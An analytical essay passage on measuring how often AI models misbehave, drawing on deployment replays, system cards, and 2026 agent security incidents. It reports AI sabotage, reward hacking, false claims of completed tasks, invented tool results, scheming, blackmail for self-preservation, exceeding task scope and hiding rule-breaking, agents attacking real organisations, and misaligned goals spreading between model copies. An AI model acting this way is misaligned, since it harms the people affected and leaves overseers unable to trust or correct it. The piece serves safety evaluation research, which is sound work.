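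*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast the answers to 568 questions. At face value, this makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But forecasting errors would correlate even without shared training. For example, two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance will make identical errors whatever happens. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so the models do seem unusually similar, though the human figures come from earlier research, not from people who answered the same questions.

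A high correlation is not enough to identify its cause. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate the quality of teaching from classroom transcripts, then compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The models' ratings resembled each other more than they resembled those of human experts. The choice of model and prompting method accounted for only 15% of the variation in error. Hardy and Kim take this as a sign that shared pretraining explains much of the rest.

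The split of the variance can't establish that, though it may be true. If pupils in one class learned unusually much for reasons that don't appear in the transcript, every model would make a large error on that class, whatever its pretraining. Shared errors can come from the questions, a faulty answer key, similar training text or one model's training on another's output. Of these, only the answer key is easy to check. In the study of rough estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average errors by about 5%.

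It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to unsafe behaviour. In the workplace simulations by Lynch and colleagues, almost all the secret sabotage came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model from another developer might well have caught it. Such a model would have been a much less reliable check on altered financial records, because models from most developers altered them.

### Designs that would separate the sources, and their cost

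Researchers can isolate the effect of chance in post-training by post-training one base model several times. They need several pretraining runs on the same data to isolate the effect of the run, and several runs on each of several datasets to isolate the effect of the pretraining data. They can isolate the effect of safety training by giving the same base models different safety data.

Chang and colleagues recorded about 745 GPU-hours (hours on one Nvidia H200 processor) for pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 32 for post-training and testing one. The table combines these compute figures with the earlier error estimates to compare four ways of measuring a data recipe's average failure rate.

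| Design | Standard error | GPU-hours with pretraining | GPU-hours with public base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base model, one version | 3.4 points | 777 | 32 |
| One base model, 12 versions | 2.8 points | 1,130 | 380 |
| Three base models, one version each | 2.0 points | 2,330 | 95 |
| Three base models, four versions each | 1.7 points | 2,620 | 380 |

With public base models, three versions from three runs cost less and give more precise estimates than 12 versions of one run. If the researchers have to pay for pretraining, the most economical design has about four versions per base model, because extra versions cost little compared with pretraining. Either way, they need at least two versions of each base model to separate the effect of the pretraining run from chance variation in post-training.

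The compute required rises steeply with model size. Chang and colleagues cite a set of ten pretraining runs at 7 billion parameters that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each on an older type of processor. A single run at the scale of the larger Olmo 3 model took up to about 1.2 million GPU-hours. Instead of repeating a run of that size, a developer could post-train several small base models from its own data and check whether the differences between runs shrink as the models grow. The existing results, from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, cover too narrow a range to show a trend.

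Another option, which takes less compute, is to branch off near the end of a single pretraining run. Chang and colleagues report that other researchers found that branches differing only in the last 1% of their training text refuse differently after identical post-training. Comparing these branches can't reveal weaknesses that the run acquired earlier, because all the branches inherit them.

Outsiders who test a closed model usually have access to only one base model, perhaps in several versions. They can measure its failure rate and find the prompts it fails on, but they can't tell which weaknesses another training run on the same data would have avoided. If all the versions fail on a prompt, the fault may lie in the base model, in the safety training they share or in the judge.

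Intervening on a model can identify causes that comparing its versions can't. Lewontin thought geneticists should study how each genotype responds to each environment, but noted that this is impossible for complex human traits because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. Researchers can run this kind of experiment on a model by copying its weights exactly, changing one thing in each copy and giving every copy the same prompts. Orgad and colleagues found one cause of harmful answers by deleting a small set of weights, which made those answers much rarer. That cause could have been present in every version of the model, and it would then have added nothing to the variance between them.

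## What records of deployed models show

Experiments on copies of a model can identify a cause of failure, but they can't show how often that failure happens in ordinary use. Measuring that requires records of real conversations and of agents doing real work. These records could also show which users, conversations and model versions the failures come from, but developers hold nearly all of the records and usually publish only totals, such as an overall failure rate.

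### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Much of the public evidence comes from the study of deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. They wanted to predict a new model's failure rates before its release, so they had it respond to messages that users had already sent to the previous model:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
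2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have a judge, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, check every response for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

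The team used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. The list had 20 categories, of which 11 covered harmful content or advice and most of the other nine covered dishonesty. The sample left out business customers, OpenAI employees, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

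OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in a million messages would be too rare for it to measure, but would still happen 1,000 times in every billion messages.

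When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between releases, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's test set of past failures did little better than chance. But many rates changed little from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and assuming no change would have worked about as well overall. The replays gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed most.

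Williams and colleagues improved their method and revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model was released, but before they looked at the outcomes.

Models often recognise built scenarios as tests, which is one problem that replays avoid. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and about 99% or more of conventional test sessions.

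### How rates differ between categories and contexts

The table shows flagged responses per 100,000 for some of the 20 categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False claims to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
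| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The first four rows account for 72% of GPT-5.4's flags across the 20 categories, compared with 20% under an even split. All four are kinds of dishonesty, which tests built around harmful requests would mostly miss. At most 1.4% of responses had a flag of any kind. Each flag counts equally, whether the model falsely claimed that a task was finished or helped with a violent crime.

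The smallest rates depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 50,000 for self-harm, more than half of the 3.7 flags per 100,000 would be mistakes. A close match between forecast and outcome doesn't rule this out, because the same judge labelled both and would probably make the same mistakes in each.

Rates also changed from week to week while the model stayed the same. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the difference between successive releases. The release made more difference than the week only among the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI was updating its system prompts during these weeks, so the variation doesn't come from users alone. It suggests that for most kinds of failure, the model version matters less than what users ask and how OpenAI has set up the product.

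The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on which conversations are replayed. Williams and colleagues repeated the replays with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, so outsiders could learn something from public chats, but not much about small differences between models.

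### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do a calculation but behaved as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which generally means earning a high score in training in a way the developer didn't intend. It was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the four releases, which would put its rate above 322 per 100,000, or more than 600 cases in the sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.1 conversations.

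One version of the model therefore repeated the same mistake across hundreds of conversations. The failures were concentrated by category and version but probably spread over many users and prompts, though OpenAI has published no breakdown that would confirm that spread. According to Williams and colleagues, replaying GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1 would have revealed the problem before release. The old conversations didn't need to contain the failure, because the new model produced it when responding to them.

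Calculator hacking continued after GPT-5.1. The rate fell to 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 but rose to 35.2 in GPT-5.4, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. This was the largest forecast error for that release.

To find the source of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay software and tools. Without that difference, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5. GPT-5.4 must therefore have produced calculator hacking at least eight times as often in ChatGPT as in replays of similar conversations. Testing the same weights outside ChatGPT would have badly underestimated how often this failure occurred.

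This problem is greater for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one session. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model imitated the tools' replies. When this model had access to the original session, the code from that time and past tool results, a judge trying to pick out the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

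### What the replays leave out about users and prompts

Williams and colleagues report only totals, so their results can't show whether a few users account for most of the failures. Even the full sample might not help much, because it covers such a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic that most users in it probably appear only once. A tester who sees one message per user can't tell whether a failure was bad luck or whether that user's requests often lead to failures, just as a tester who sees one response per prompt can't tell model A from model B. To measure concentration by user, OpenAI would have to sample users and then collect many messages from each.

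The published method draws one response to each conversation. At a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, GPT-5.4's sample contains about 250 cases of calculator hacking. Drawing 20 new responses to each of those conversations, in a setup that matched the product, would take only 5,000 responses. This test would show whether those conversations reliably cause calculator hacking or whether GPT-5.4 does it occasionally across a much larger number of similar conversations.

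There seems to be little published evidence on what share of unsafe exchanges comes from a few users or from long conversations. Researchers who study this will need to count failures per response. If a model fails on one response in 1,000, regardless of the user or the length of the conversation, a conversation with two responses has a 0.2% chance of containing a failure, and one with 100 responses has a 9.5% chance. Long conversations and heavy users would then seem more prone to failures only because they involve more responses.

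### Finding failures from users' reactions

A replay study needs a way to recognise misbehaviour, and an automated search may overlook kinds that nobody has thought of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes an OpenAI method in which an AI judge looks for conversations where the user's mood gets worse, then considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it. The judge scores each problem's severity from 0 to 7, and a further step groups similar problems.

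In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted whole rows of data without warning. In another, it kept promising for hours to deliver work it couldn't do. In a third, it ended almost every response with the same offer over eight consecutive turns. Each of those responses would look harmless alone, so a judge that labels only the last response, as in the replay study, would probably miss the pattern.

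Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Checking these conversations is therefore a good way to find violations, but it can miss most of them. If the mood worsened in a tenth of conversations and the rest contained violations half as often, checking those where it worsened would find at most 18% of the conversations with violations. This approach will also tend to miss failures that please the user, such as useful instructions for a crime.

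Sheahan found that GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in honesty and in following instructions. These differences matched what users had been saying in public. However, different versions may attract different users, so comparing their conversations isolates the effect of the model less well than replaying the same conversation with each version.

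### Snapshots in system cards

The main public sources on failures by checkpoint are system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests of several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots. When a system prompt told early snapshots to deceive users, for example to sell them sham medical products, they complied almost every time. The final model complied much less often. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts, but fixing the problem also took several other changes.

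Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such high rates of scheming in one of the early snapshots that it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot even internally. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the final model, but it concluded from similar scenarios of its own that the model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

Other failures appeared in every snapshot, including sometimes taking harmful actions for self-preservation in extreme scenarios. In one scenario, Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs even when its planned replacement was described as sharing its values.

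An early snapshot of an Anthropic model sometimes behaved as if it had instructions from a fictional company that researchers had invented for an experiment on deceptive AI. The behaviour seems to have started in pretraining, where the data included about 150,000 transcripts from that experiment. Anthropic used further training to remove most but not all of it.

These snapshots are not comparable to the random seeds in the fine-tuning experiments, because Anthropic kept changing the training in response to the failures it found. The difference between an early and a late snapshot therefore includes the effect of those changes.

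Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, relies more on actual use. Staff worked with several versions during development, and Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test and it stopped similar tests for everyone. In a few others, it tried to hide that it had broken a rule. Nearly all the incidents, and all of the most severe ones, involved earlier versions.

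The failures also clustered by context. Attempts to get round restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of responses. They were most common when the model lacked the access it needed for a task, or when a fault stopped it from finishing. Staff might therefore prevent some of them by giving the agent the right permissions at the start, without changing the model.

Anthropic found fewer than one clear cover-up by the model per million coding transcripts, and none by the model's final version. Finding none is reassuring only if staff used the final version enough. If the true rate were one in a million, Anthropic would need about three million transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

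Before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview in their coding tools, a team tested the first version for 24 hours. The team found no sign of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use. Anthropic explains that the worst failures were rare and that its automated tests poorly imitated the long sessions it was most worried about.

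### Choosing the checkpoint that passes

Critics argue that this process weakens the tests as evidence. If a developer keeps testing and adjusting checkpoints until one passes, the released model will have passed whether or not it is safe.

Part of the problem is that a checkpoint can pass a test by luck. Suppose each of 20 checkpoints fails on 1% of responses, like model B, and the developer will release the first one with no failures in 300 responses. Each checkpoint has only a 4.9% chance of passing, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will. This is easy to correct, because that checkpoint would fail a second test with 300 new responses 95% of the time.

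Correcting for a model that has learned the test is harder. If a developer finds model A's ten bad prompts and trains the model to refuse them, repeating the test will show no failures, but similar prompts outside the test may still produce unsafe behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues saw something like this when training on situations close to their tests improved the scores but not the results of a broader audit. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would also keep passing, however often the developer repeated it.

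Anthropic researchers who worked on the Opus 4 assessment replied that they hadn't adjusted the model against a fixed set of tests. People and AI auditors kept inventing new situations, and when one test had strongly influenced the training, the team gave more weight to others. The researchers also thought a deceptive model would probably have made a visible mistake at some earlier checkpoint. They said the assessment was never meant to prove that Opus 4 was safe, and that they considered the model safe to release because it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

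These replies answer part of the objection. New situations are much harder to train against than old ones. But one of the researchers acknowledged that a developer could also keep adjusting a model until its best testers found nothing, and the team hadn't reserved any tests for the end. Looking at earlier checkpoints helps detect deception that develops gradually, but is less useful if the deception appears late in training.

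Tests based on past failures have a similar bias. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added tests that continue real sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 or an earlier Mythos version had misbehaved. As Anthropic points out, a new model that behaved just as badly, but in different situations, would look better on these tests than it should.

Developers could publish the results for every checkpoint, which would show how many failed before one passed. Anthropic already applies a stricter rule internally for dangerous capabilities. When it decided which safeguards Opus 4 needed, it used the scores achieved by any snapshot, not only the final model. That rule would be too strict for misbehaviour that later training has fixed. Records from after release are another check, because they did not exist when the developer chose the checkpoint.

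### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Some counts from security incidents in 2026 are striking, but they come from small samples. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on cybersecurity challenges when some of them took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

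One action in a run often leads to the next, so it is better to count runs than actions. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the test covered seven models, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. That leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

We also need to know how many runs each model had, which the published totals don't include. If the 122 runs were divided evenly, each model had 17 or 18, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about half of its runs. With that split, if all seven models were equally prone to unsanctioned action, the chance that one of them would account for at least nine of the ten runs where it occurred would be less than two in a million. But if Mythos 5 had 110 of the 122 runs, we would expect it to account for about nine of the ten even if the models didn't differ. In that case, if GPT-5.6 Sol had only five runs, its rate of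 one in five would be higher than Mythos 5's.

The five models with no recorded actions may not be safe either. A model with no cases in 17 runs could still have a true rate of nearly 20%.

The rates also don't apply to ordinary use. Scientific American reports that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In a technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI writes that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. Some agents left behind accounts and files that later agents could have reused, so the runs may not be fully independent.

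Anthropic has investigated security incidents involving its own models and found two problems in all of them, in varying degrees. The models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they would take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Milder forms had appeared in earlier system cards. This fits a weakness that several Claude models share, but a few incidents can't show whether the weakness comes from a common base model, similar training or the kind of task.

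### Seven hundred agents

The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to provide a much larger sample. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack during a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, the 58% participation rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But they shared weights, a task and a message board. Any one of these could have led hundreds of agents to do the same thing, and we can't separate their effects using a single incident. The incident is therefore closer to one observation than to 1,200 when estimating how often such an attack would happen again.

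Contact between agents can also make a rare failure common. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an attack by itself, and once one starts, 700 of them join in. A tester who ran the agents separately would record a failure rate of 0.1%. When all 1,200 run together, there is a 70% chance that at least one will start an attack, so on average about 41% of agents will take part.

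To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to repeat the test in a closed environment and change one thing at a time. They could give the same agents the same task without contact, or keep the contact and mix in agents built on a different model. They would need to run the whole group many times under each condition, because each run counts as one case.

### Misalignment that spreads during deployment

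A model that behaves well at release might also change its behaviour while in use. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is the most plausible way for current AI systems to become consistently misaligned, though still quite unlikely for now. In its scenario, a model's motives are mostly harmless, but one running copy adopts a harmful goal in some rare context, perhaps a very ambitious task. Tests before release miss this because they never include that context. The copy then influences others through shared files or the internet, or in the worst case by interfering with the systems that run them.

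A long-term goal is especially likely to spread in this way, because recruiting other copies helps achieve it. The model also wouldn't have to deceive its developer throughout training and testing, since the problem wouldn't exist until later.

Suppose misbehaviour spreads between copies of a model like a disease, with each copy that misbehaves leading R others to do the same, on average. If R is 0.5, each original case becomes two in total. If R is 0.9, it becomes ten, and if R is 1 or more, the spread can continue until people stop it or no copies are left to affect. A rise in R from 0.5 to 0.9 could therefore increase the failure rate fivefold without any change in how often a copy misbehaves by itself. The failures would also be concentrated in a few outbreaks, so a record of use that contained no outbreak would make the model look very safe.

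Redwood Research cites one real example, a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The episode shows that a strange trait can spread through public posts, but the trait was neither hidden nor part of a long-term plan. The agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated on a much larger scale, but they did so on a shared task. Neither case shows a copy of a model passing on a lasting goal of its own.

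Of the company reports Redwood Research compared, only Anthropic's risk report for Mythos Preview discussed this kind of spread. Anthropic's main reassurance was that the model isn't good enough at planning and acting in secret to avoid being noticed quickly. Redwood Research largely agrees but expects this to change soon.

A developer could also argue that misalignment did not spread between copies in any earlier deployment, so it probably won't with the next, slightly more capable model. Redwood Research considers this argument weak because growing capability is what would make the spread possible. Misaligned copies might also wait and concentrate their attempts in the few situations where they are most likely to succeed. Redwood Research recommends that companies check a model's behaviour throughout deployment and develop tests specifically for spread between copies.
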